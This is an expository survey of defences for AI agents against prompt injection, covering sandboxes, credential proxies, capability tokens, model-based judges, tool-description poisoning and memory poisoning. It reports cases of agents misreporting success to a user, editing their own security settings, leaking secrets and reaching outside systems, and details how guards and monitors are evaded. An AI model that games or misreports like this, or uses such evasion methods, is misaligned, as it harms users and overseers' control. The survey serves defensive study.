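The strict sandbox prevented every harmful effect but also blocked every ordinary task that needed the network. One task in the first study and half the tasks in the second needed it, so the drop in useful work mostly reflects how many upload tasks Singh and Srinivasa wrote.

The mediator restored all the uploads, including those that contained secrets. The sandbox still protected files in B3, but it did not protect against leaks through the approved service because the mediator had opened a route around it. In the first study, the agent completed the user's task in all 11 harmful runs, so a user who checked only for the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

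The line check looked successful in the first study, but in the second it missed both runs of one attack. The secret file contained a line with a variable name followed by the secret value. The agent sent only the value, so the upload contained no complete line from the file and the check allowed it.

A further study of 72 runs included two attacks that encoded the secret in base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain characters. The line check missed both of them too. Singh and Srinivasa's own detector missed three leaks in other configurations, which they found only by decoding the uploads afterwards. They also tried refusing all uploads and shell commands once the agent had read the secret file. No attack caused harm under this rule, but the rule also blocked the ordinary uploads, as a fence would.

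The 72 runs supported file confinement more clearly. When an attack tried to write to a protected file through an alias, the rules on proposed calls missed it, but the sandbox blocked it because it checked the real file.

Singh and Srinivasa then replaced their own controls with two existing products in an 80-run study. SafeAgents scans proposed calls and refers some to a language model, and OpenShell provides the sandbox. With mediation, the ordinary uploads worked again, but in both runs of one attack the scanner let an encoded copy of the whole secret file reach the service without referring the request to the model. Twelve of the 80 runs have no score because the model failed to return a readable verdict, so the totals are hard to compare.

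Their last approach was to list exactly what the mediator could send. In 12 runs, they compared three arrangements, one of which accepted only four fixed versions of a public status message. That arrangement blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both ordinary uploads because the agent had written a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule expected a line break. The agent then told the user that publication had succeeded. Four final runs used a rule that accepted harmless differences in formatting, decoded the message and compared it with the public text. Both attacks failed and both ordinary uploads arrived.

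That rule works because there is only one public message to send. Nobody could write such a list for a status report that the agent writes anew each day. Still, the studies strongly support the view that approving a destination does not approve the contents sent there. The schedule assistant's two-state policy had the same gap.

The counts are much weaker as estimates of how often this happens. Singh and Srinivasa wrote small sets of tasks, used one model in each study and did not let attackers adapt to the defences. Each task ran only twice per configuration, and two runs of the same task are not independent evidence.

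### Credentials the agent never holds

A mediator can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, the agent sends a request without credentials to a proxy outside its boundary. The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent never receives the key, so hostile text can't make the agent reveal it.

Some programs refuse to start without a key, so Claude Code can give them a false one. The process that Anthropic describes has four steps:

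1. Claude Code replaces the real key with a placeholder inside the sandbox.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the key.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks whether the destination may receive the real key.
4. If so, the proxy substitutes the real key and sends the request.

If the command prints the placeholder or sends it to another site, the attacker gets a useless string. But this protection depends on careful configuration. If the user doesn't specify which sites may receive a key, the proxy will send the real key to every allowed site. If the user gives a pattern for finding a secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the protection, so sandboxed commands can read the original file.

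Hiding a key prevents theft but not misuse. A proxy that adds the user's mail password to every request also adds it to requests that the hostile invitation caused. The attacker never learns the password, but the agent can still search the mailbox and send the reset code. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which the proxy supplies the authority.

The credential's permissions therefore have to be narrow as well. In Anthropic's cloud service, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and the agent inside gets credentials limited to repository access. If the agent leaks one of these, the attacker gets less than full access to the user's account.

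### A right to make one payment

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) takes this further by issuing a separate right for each tool call. The right is a token that trusted software signs cryptographically, so the agent can't forge or alter it. Each token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and has an expiry time and a limit on uses. This is close to Hardy's original idea of a capability.

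In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. When the agent proposes a payment, the process is as follows:

1. A wrapper around the tools sends the proposed call and the model's stated purpose to a policy engine.
2. The engine checks that the policy allows this purpose and that the agent already holds a token for reading the balance.
3. It checks that the recipient came from the user's request or another trusted source, and not only from untrusted text.
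4. It checks that the agent's other tokens don't create a forbidden combination.
5. If the remaining checks also pass, it issues the token.
6. A separate gateway verifies the token and sends the call to the bank tool.

The purpose alone offers little protection, because a misled model can describe a payment to an attacker as paying a bill. The check on the recipient offers more. The published token contains no fingerprint of the arguments, so the design also relies on the wrapper to pass the gateway the same recipient that the engine checked.

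One agent can delegate a token to another, but only with equal or smaller rights. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, call limit *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The child can do only what the parent could do, for no longer and no more often. The remaining depth falls at each step, so the chain must end.

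AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused call or other anomaly. After three anomalies, the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, and AgentCap withdraws all the agent's rights. An injection could therefore stop the agent's work just by provoking a few refused calls. The banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so one refusal would block them until the score recovered, which would take about 80 normal results by the published formula.

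On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. However, task completion under attack also fell, by 11.9 points with GPT-4o and 7.6 with GPT-5.4.

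Each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao also knew the benchmark's tools and user tasks when they wrote the AgentDojo policies. They fixed the policies before testing and included no rules about particular attacks, but a company would rarely know its users' tasks in advance. Knowing the tasks probably accounts for some of AgentCap's advantage over Progent, which had to generate its policies while running. With GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.4% of tasks and Progent completed 68.0%.

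Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o only changed what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy left unprotected or an untrusted field that nobody had labelled.

### Releasing one message to one recipient

Agent libOS separates the right to act from permission to send particular data. The first is a conjunction, so a call may run only if every condition holds:

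live process ∧ capability ∧ task limit ∧ policy or human approval ∧ budget ∧ checked operation

The task limit restricts what an agent may do in its current job even if it holds broader capabilities. A person's approval can't replace a missing capability. Agents can write new tools and start other agents, but Zhang designed the system so that doing so gives them no new rights over existing resources. The host, the trusted program that runs the agents, sets the remote addresses and credentials. The model may choose a service from a list but can't enter a new address or key.

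Sending data requires a second decision. Agent libOS labels data by sensitivity and source, and the host lists the recipients and the maximum sensitivity each may receive. If a message is too sensitive for automatic delivery but within the recipient's maximum, a person can approve a one-time release. The approval covers only that exact message, its sources, its recipient and the agent's current task, and the agent can't pass it to another agent.

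This addresses the gap that Singh and Srinivasa found. Once the agent had read the secret file, the file's label would apply to any upload the agent composed, however the agent had encoded the secret. An honest status report written afterwards would carry the same label and might need a person's approval, a drawback Zhang accepts. The protection fails if the host has listed the upload service as suitable for secrets.

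Zhang reports that all 33 tasks in the main safety tests passed, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals in 119 checks for each. These tests followed fixed plans, so they mainly show that the program does what its designer intended. In a smaller test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe. Neither result is much evidence of how the system would fare against an attacker who studies it.

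The list of trusted components is at least as useful as the test results, since few designs publish one this complete. For Agent libOS, it contains:

- the managers inside the runtime and the host code that assembles them
- whoever issues capabilities
- the person who approves an action or a release
- the software that provides files, network access and other services
- any extension modules the host has accepted
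- the policies registered for each service
- the Python interpreter
- the database
- the operating system

The trusted components also include the graphical interface, if someone turns it on, and any administrator who can edit the database. The model, its generated code and the files it reads are not trusted. Some trusted components have broad access. For example, an MCP server running on the same machine has the full access of the host's account. Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS is an operating-system sandbox, so an agent that can run native code still needs one beneath Agent libOS.

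### The kernel, the settings and the services beyond

A sandbox can restrain a worst-case model because its limits don't depend on why a program tries to open a file or connect to a server. Those limits rely first on the kernel, or on the virtual machine software if the agent has its own kernel. An ordinary sandbox therefore relies on much more code than SoundGate's decision logic contains, although people have used and attacked the sandbox's underlying code for far longer.

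Confinement also depends on correct configuration, because one broad exception or one writable startup file can undo a restriction elsewhere. Several of Claude Code's defaults allow weaker confinement so that the agent can keep working. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems, in some cases because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

The mediator needs particular care because it has the network access and credentials that the sandbox withholds. It must identify each request's real destination and check whether the contents may be sent there. By default, Claude Code's proxy does neither reliably, because it accepts the site name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore be able to use an allowed name to reach a different site.

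Every service that the agent can reach is also trusted with whatever the agent can send. Allowing all of `github.com` lets an agent fetch public code, but it may also let the agent publish private code in a stranger's repository. A sandbox around the agent cannot stop a recipient from forwarding the data it receives. Even an agent with no other network access usually has to contact its model. Unless that model runs locally, its provider receives the user's prompts and the files the agent reads.

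## Using language models as guards

A mediator that applies fixed rules can't detect whether a newly written status report contains something private, because that depends on what the text means. Many designers therefore let a language model make some security decisions.

Some developers train the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions, so the same model serves as both agent and guard. Others run a classifier over text before the agent reads it, or have a second model judge each action before it runs. The classifier and the second model both become part of the trusted computing base, because an attack that either one wrongly accepts will go ahead unless something else stops it.

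### Training the agent to resist

Trained resistance has improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5 on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. The most resistant model from another company, Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although Anthropic ran these tests itself.

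A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that an attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

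### Classifiers that read the input

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, includes a classifier that scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that suspicious text still reaches the agent, but with a warning attached. The agent's model then has to heed the warning.

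*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google classifier that checks every page Chrome's agent sees and blocks actions based on content it identifies as an attack. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch every attack.

Guard models have to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can word it to deceive them. They also miss attacks that aren't in the text they read. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the initial prompts of coding agents. Llama Guard blocked no harmless prompts, but 84% of attacks succeeded, many because they were hidden in tools or code. About half of the attacks succeeded even when they were plain commands injected into the prompt.

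### How AgentBouncer judges system calls

Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer for attacks hidden inside tools. In their main example, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised, then deletes a system file containing group passwords. Neither the agent's request nor the tool's reply reveals the deletion, so a monitor that checks only tool calls and replies can't catch it.

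AgentBouncer intercepts the system calls that the tool makes. The Linux kernel pauses each call that would open a file, run a program, use the network or manage a process. AgentBouncer describes the call by its operation, its target and, for files, whether it reads or writes. A proxy handles web requests and decrypts them, so that their addresses and contents are available too. AgentBouncer then decides as follows:

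1. If the model has already ruled on the same request during this run, reuse the ruling.
2. Otherwise, look for a match in a fixed profile. The default profile has 60 rules, all of which allow access to things such as system programs and shared libraries.
3. Otherwise, check whether the model has approved a whole directory or group of web addresses that includes the target.
4. Otherwise, ask the model and store its answer.

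The guard model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the intercepted request. It judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however necessary it seems. The less clearly necessary a request is, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. Creating a scratch file in a temporary directory is therefore acceptable even if its purpose isn't clear yet. Adding a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a shell starts, may be acceptable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but not if the task is to update a README.

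A refusal blocks only a single system call. The tool receives a permission error and can often continue, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily end the task.

The stored decisions and fixed rules limit the time and cost this adds. A task without an attack required 28,167 decisions on average, of which only 7.8 went to the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending nearly all of them to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the full system, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost less than half a cent more.

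AgentBouncer was tested on an agent that had to fix real software issues while facing attacks. The attacks pursued 85 harmful goals, each in four ways: an injected command, a malicious tool, a planted script that an injection told the agent to run, and a code repository whose tests triggered the attack. AgentBouncer was compared with three other systems. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls, Drift uses models to check calls against a plan, and AgentSentinel uses a model to judge system events after they happen and kills the process if they look harmful.

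| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Legitimate tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

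AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion by `validate_patch`, but only after the file was gone. Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. Joos and Pradel had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to an agent with a general shell, which may have put both at a disadvantage.

Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that don't look harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in `.bashrc` succeeded, because the model is told that the agent is writing to the file but not what it is writing. Two attacks succeeded because of stored approvals. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read of processor information and extended its approval to the whole `/sys` directory, so a later malicious read there went through without review.

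AgentBouncer depends on the model's judgement, but Joos and Pradel also trust the user's task, the program that runs the agent, the kernel, the installed system tools and the company that supplies the model. That company may receive sensitive data, because the contents of web requests go to the model for review. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee and recommend using AgentBouncer alongside restricted permissions and other controls.

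### What the judge is allowed to read

A model that judges actions can make better-informed decisions if it reads more, but anything it reads that an attacker can write may mislead it. AgentBouncer withholds tool results from its judge but supplies the task description and the agent's explanation, both of which an injection can influence. Attacks that put text in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for those that didn't. Joos and Pradel attribute most of the difference to actions that weren't clearly harmful, which the injected text made look intended.

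Chrome's action checker, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each action the planner proposes and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. Parker writes that this design ensures the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". A hostile page can still affect the critic indirectly, because a planner that has read the page chooses the action and so affects what the critic receives. Parker calls the critic a "high-trust system component", which is accurate in the technical sense, but reports no attack success rates. Google Cloud later promised that the critic would veto a hijacked action "instantly", which is more than a model can guarantee.

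The judge in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve a call. It also removes tool results, where injections usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address, the judge can reject the resulting tool call without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the settings to be sent.

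Anthropic compared this arrangement with others and found that adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When the judge was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A restricted view hides the source of each value from the judge. If the user asks the schedule assistant to write to everyone attending a meeting, the judge can't distinguish a colleague's address from one that came from the hostile invitation. A label on the address could supply this information without exposing the judge to the invitation's text.

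When one agent directs another, the second agent's judge would mistake the instruction for a user's request, as CaMeL's messaging agent did. Anthropic therefore has the judge review the instruction before the first agent sends it, and review the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The 52 cases are too few for a precise rate, but they came from real work rather than from an attacker trying to defeat the judge.

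Auto mode did better in Anthropic's later tests. In the study where professional testers rarely refused a dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, then supplied attacks designed to find the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic used some of them to improve the judge, and the share it missed across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

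Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the test provides little evidence of what the guard contributed. A guard's effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate fell from 19.0% to 5.8% when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on, but the remaining risk was still substantial. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison.

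Even a judge that makes no mistakes can't catch actions that are never sent to it. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project directory without consulting the judge, on the reasoning that the user can review and reverse them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions, many because they were file edits of this kind. The 128 scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the percentage isn't a typical failure rate.

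### Why a low error rate is not a guarantee

Suppose a guard wrongly accepts 1% of attacks, and each attempt is independent of the others. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of attempts, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and over 99% with 100. Some attacks evidently keep failing however often they are repeated, while others work easily.

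A 1% error rate doesn't make a guard safe. The guard might always reject 99 versions of an attack and always accept the hundredth. An attacker who picks a version at random would succeed 1% of the time, but an adaptive attacker can learn from failures, find the accepted version, and use it every time against everyone with the same guard. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

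Christodorescu and colleagues contrast a model in the trusted base with a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. Other defences can build on that feature because it works every time. Nobody can prove that a language model will do the same, and attackers can search efficiently for text that looks harmless but causes the wrong decision. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on a language model.

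Limiting attempts helps to some extent. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the judge and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available. An attacker can still try again in another session or with another user.

Adding a second guard doesn't necessarily multiply the protection. If an injection gets past the agent 1% of the time and the judge 1% of the time, it would get past both once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent. But the two may share weaknesses, especially if they use the same model, as the agent and the judge did in AgentBouncer's tests. Anthropic hides tool results from its judge, which is a sensible way to reduce this overlap because the text that compromised the agent can't affect the judge directly.

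### Keeping the guard inside fixed limits

The best argument for model guards is that fixed rules can't judge meaning. For example, no general rule about `.bashrc` could determine whether a given user wants the file changed. Without its model, AgentBouncer stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks, and none if a task counts only when the agent saved its changes to the source code.

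As with trust scores, a guard's mistakes do less harm if it can only refuse access, not grant it. Let *F* be the set of actions that fixed rules allow and *G* the set that the model approves. If an action needs both approvals, the agent can perform only

*F* ∩ *G* ⊆ *F*.

An attacker who completely fools the model gains nothing outside *F*. In AgentBouncer's default arrangement, however, the model can approve requests that the fixed profile doesn't cover. The agent can perform anything in *F* ∪ *G*, so a mistaken approval lets it act outside *F*. Users can add fixed refusals that the model can't override, but the default profile contains none.

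Some limits that seem fixed still depend on a model's judgement. Chrome's designers want to confine the agent to websites relevant to its task, but a variant of the critic decides which new sites are relevant. By contrast, an ordinary software check restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones. Claude Code has "hard deny" rules against actions such as sending secrets outside, which the judge should never approve, but the judge still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule.

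*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents that tries to apply fixed limits before relying on a model's judgment. An agent may do only what its developer, its operator and the current context all allow. Ordinary software checks each tool call and consults a model only if the call is ambiguous or could have serious effects. The kernel then confines the running tool to a list of permitted files and network addresses. Another model screens incoming text for attacks.

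Zou and colleagues leave both guard models out of their formal list of trusted components. They later acknowledge, more accurately, that both "sit *inside* the trusted computing base" because their decisions affect what reaches the agent and which actions it may take. They also claim that security doesn't degrade when a model makes a mistake, but this is true only of limits that no model helps to set. In part of their design, the model that reviews tool calls contributes to the list the kernel enforces, so the kernel could enforce a mistaken approval, provided it falls within the agent's signed maximum permissions. They suggest investigating whether fixed checks could replace that model entirely. They have not yet measured how well the system withstands attacks.

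## Tool descriptions, memory and settings as trusted inputs

A fixed rule protects an agent only if an attacker can't change what the rule relies on. CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions, and a monitor reads the file that holds its policy. Outsiders can often write to such inputs, sometimes through the agent itself. Designers often treat them as clean because, unlike the hostile invitation, they don't arrive with the data for a task.

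### Descriptions the planner has to read

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema listing the arguments it accepts. The agent adds these to the model's input before the user asks for anything, so they reach even a planner that never receives calendar entries.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Suppose the schedule assistant's user installs a weather tool whose description includes a rule that all email must go through a "relay" address. The planner may put that address in its plan, even though the user never asked about the weather and the weather tool never runs. CaMeLoT would then treat the address as trusted because the planner wrote it directly into the program.

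Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often such descriptions work. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, each consisting of a harmless request and a poisoned tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harm. They used three kinds of description, with these average success rates:

- A tool that imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and demands another action first: 36.7%.
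- A tool that poses as a background check and sets a rule for other operations, such as reading a login key before any file operation: 26.7%.
- A tool that changes an argument of another tool, such as the recipient of an email: 46.7%.

The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model configurations, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never refused; Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool directly, so the success rate understates how often the tool descriptions influenced the model.

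Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results for reasoning support this, as attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-32b succeeded 58.5% of the time with reasoning on and 23.7% with it off. The evidence on size is mixed, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 resisted attacks better than the 8-billion-parameter one. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models.

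When attacks from InjecAgent, which places injections in tool results, were moved into tool descriptions, they succeeded 0.1% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. An effective poisoned description needs a condition that triggers it and a plausible reason, because the model reads it long before the relevant request. A good score on injections in tool results is therefore weak evidence of resistance to poisoned descriptions.

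A newer study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks and reports an attack success rate of 22.9%. It defines success broadly. In 64.9% of the successful cases, the only evidence was that the agent had sent the attacker's tool call, while 12.1% ended in confirmed theft of a secret. A code audit found no intentional defence against poisoned tools in any of the 12 frameworks.

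### What it costs to pin a description

Christodorescu and colleagues compare tool descriptions to code that a program loads while it runs. Web browsers partly address the risks of such code by letting a page require that a third-party script hasn't changed since the developer approved it. The equivalent for agents is pinning. A person reviews a tool's definition, the program stores a digest of it, and any later change blocks the tool until someone approves the new version.

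Without pinning, a supplier can get a harmless tool approved and then change it, which *ETDI* (2025) calls a rug pull. Ordinary MCP clients often identify an approved tool by its name and don't request approval again if anything else about it changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that an approved tool hasn't changed.

Pinning a tool's definition means reviewing it again whenever it changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) calculates that pinning the whole definition would have required 2,004 new approvals for changes to a collection of existing tools. Pinning only the input schema would have required 1,197, because the other 807 were for changes only to a description or title. SchemaCaps reduces the number further by requiring approval only when an update widens what the agent can do through the tool, or when it can't determine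 whether the update does so.

That is a reasonable way to control permissions, but an attacker who rewrites only a tool's description triggers no new review, even though the planner will read the new text. Pinning only the schema leaves the same gap, while pinning only the description misses changes to the schema. SchemaCaps tested version 0.4.2 of mcp-scan, a security scanner that stored a digest of the description, and found that it gave no warning when only the schema became wider. For the schedule assistant, the 807 extra approvals seem worthwhile, though a tired reviewer may not read them.

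A reviewer also has to see everything the model will read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how a tool description can contain characters that the model receives but the approval screen doesn't display. Pinning would then preserve a poisoned description. A fixed description also doesn't control the tool's code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a publisher's signature on a release proves where the code came from, not what the code does with the data it receives.

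ToolFence keeps suppliers' descriptions away from its policy compiler, but somebody still has to vet the record that the compiler reads instead.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents store facts and preferences for later use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let text from an untrusted document enter its long-term memory. Instructions stored this way made the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker. The attack continued after the user closed the document, because each new session loaded the instructions as if they were the user's own memories.

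Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, propose a memory system that keeps track of where stored text came from. Every piece of text gets one of five labels when PerMIT stores it:

| Label | Source | Can the planner read it? | Can it go to a sensitive tool without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Typed by the user | Yes | Yes |
| U | Tool results, pasted text and summaries of untrusted text | No | No |
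| C | A copy of an exact value that the user confirmed | Yes | Only to the tool named in the confirmation |
| PC | Notes written by the planner | Yes | No |
| CC | An exact value that enough other users confirmed | Yes | Only to the tool they confirmed it for |

PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted, which closes a gap in both Willison's pattern and CaMeL. The label on stored text never changes, so when the user confirms a value, PerMIT makes a new copy labelled C and leaves the original labelled U.

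PerMIT separates the planner from a quarantined model, as Willison's pattern does. One of its examples runs over two sessions:

1. In the first session, the planner searches the web for a dentist. One result contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address. PerMIT stores the results as U and tells the planner only that the search has run.
2. The quarantined model writes a summary for later use, which is also U.
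3. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to their sister and types her address.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the number. It receives a name that stands for the result, and would receive the same name if the search had found nothing.
5. The planner requests the email with that name as the body. The address passes because the user typed it, but PerMIT pauses and displays the exact text that would go out.
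6. If this is the planted instruction, the user can reject it. If it is the phone number, the user accepts, and PerMIT sends the email and keeps a confirmed copy for that tool.

The planted instruction reaches the planner only if somebody approves it. For the schedule assistant, the calendar entries would be U, so the user would have to confirm the text of the schedule before it went to the boss.

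### What PerMIT proves

Under the first of two theorems, action integrity, every argument of a sensitive tool must be something the user typed or an exact value the user confirmed for that tool. The theorem holds however the planner chooses its calls, so it covers a worst-case model. But it doesn't tie a value to a task, a time or the other arguments of the call. A planner could send a confirmed phone number to any address the user had ever typed, or combine two separately confirmed values in a payment that nobody reviewed as a whole.

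The second theorem, reasoning integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same visible state with the same typed input and random choices. Their untrusted memory may differ completely. Let DT be everything the confirmation screens displayed and everything the user decided there, and Beh the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Untrusted memory can affect what the planner does only by changing what appears on those screens or what the user decides. An attacker can still put a convincing lie on them. Once the user has confirmed a value for any purpose, the basic design lets the planner use it in ordinary data tools, such as a web search, which could reveal it to an outsider. An optional stricter setting requires a separate confirmation for each of those tools.

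Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, has verified both theorems for the single-user core. The proofs for sharing memory between users, and for some operations on batches of data, are written out but not checked in Lean. Lean also can't confirm that a company's software matches the model.

Jiang and colleagues list the trusted components of the single-user version:

- the input channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool results
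- the names of the tools and the list of which ones are sensitive
- the interpreter, including the code that compares values and divides typed input into units
- the software that displays confirmation requests
- the tamper-evident log of what the user saw and decided

Neither model is on the list, but action integrity also assumes that the user accepts a value only if they want that exact value to go to that tool. This is a demanding assumption, since the testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command. A language model can decide instead of the user, but then its mistakes can break the guarantee.

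The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an untrusted tool result plants an instruction that becomes active in a later session. Attacks on an ordinary memory that retrieves relevant past text succeeded 80% of the time with Kimi K2.5, 20% with GPT-5.4, 10% with GLM-5 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. PerMIT reduced these rates to zero when a language model made the confirmation decisions. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded with any model. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from hiding stored text from the planner, though the two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. The attacks did not adapt to the models making the decisions, and no people took part. GPT-5.4's score for useful work fell from 99 to 79 when it judged its own confirmations, while Kimi's rose from 54 to 89.

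PerMIT also has a shared memory, where an entry can skip individual confirmation after enough users have approved it for a particular tool. This works only if an attacker can't create enough identities to supply the approvals and reviewers make reasonably independent mistakes. In the tests, none of 12 planted attacks reached the confirmed level, but every community consisted of agents using the same model family. Jiang and colleagues' simulations show that correlated errors raise the risk.

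### Settings that the agent can change

The ChatGPT flaw is one of eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues classify by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, meaning that untrusted text influenced an action or private data reached someone who shouldn't have it. The table lists the weakness behind each attack and the other principles it violated.

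| Case | Weakness | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | It searched private data without checking that the user had authorised each step | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A testing tool could make any local service public | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Untrusted text could become a stored memory | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent could edit its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
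| DeepSeek | Text from an uploaded file could run as code in the browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The terminal obeyed control codes in a model's output | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent used logged-in sites without checking where a request came from | Human weak link |
| Devin, leaked secrets | General-purpose tools could send secrets anywhere | Least privilege |
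| Cursor | The agent could read files outside its project | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A command that needed no approval could carry data out | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page could persuade an agent to run commands | Least privilege, human weak link |

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, most clearly violated Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. Its settings file listed the commands it could run without approval and the servers it could use. The agent could write to that file, so an injection could make it grant itself new permissions, and the check would then enforce the new settings.

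The discussion of the Cursor case also lists complete mediation and tamper resistance, but the paper's summary table marks neither. The table seems right about tamper resistance, because the attack worked only if a developer had already turned off approval prompts, and the description doesn't mention the agent changing its own controls.

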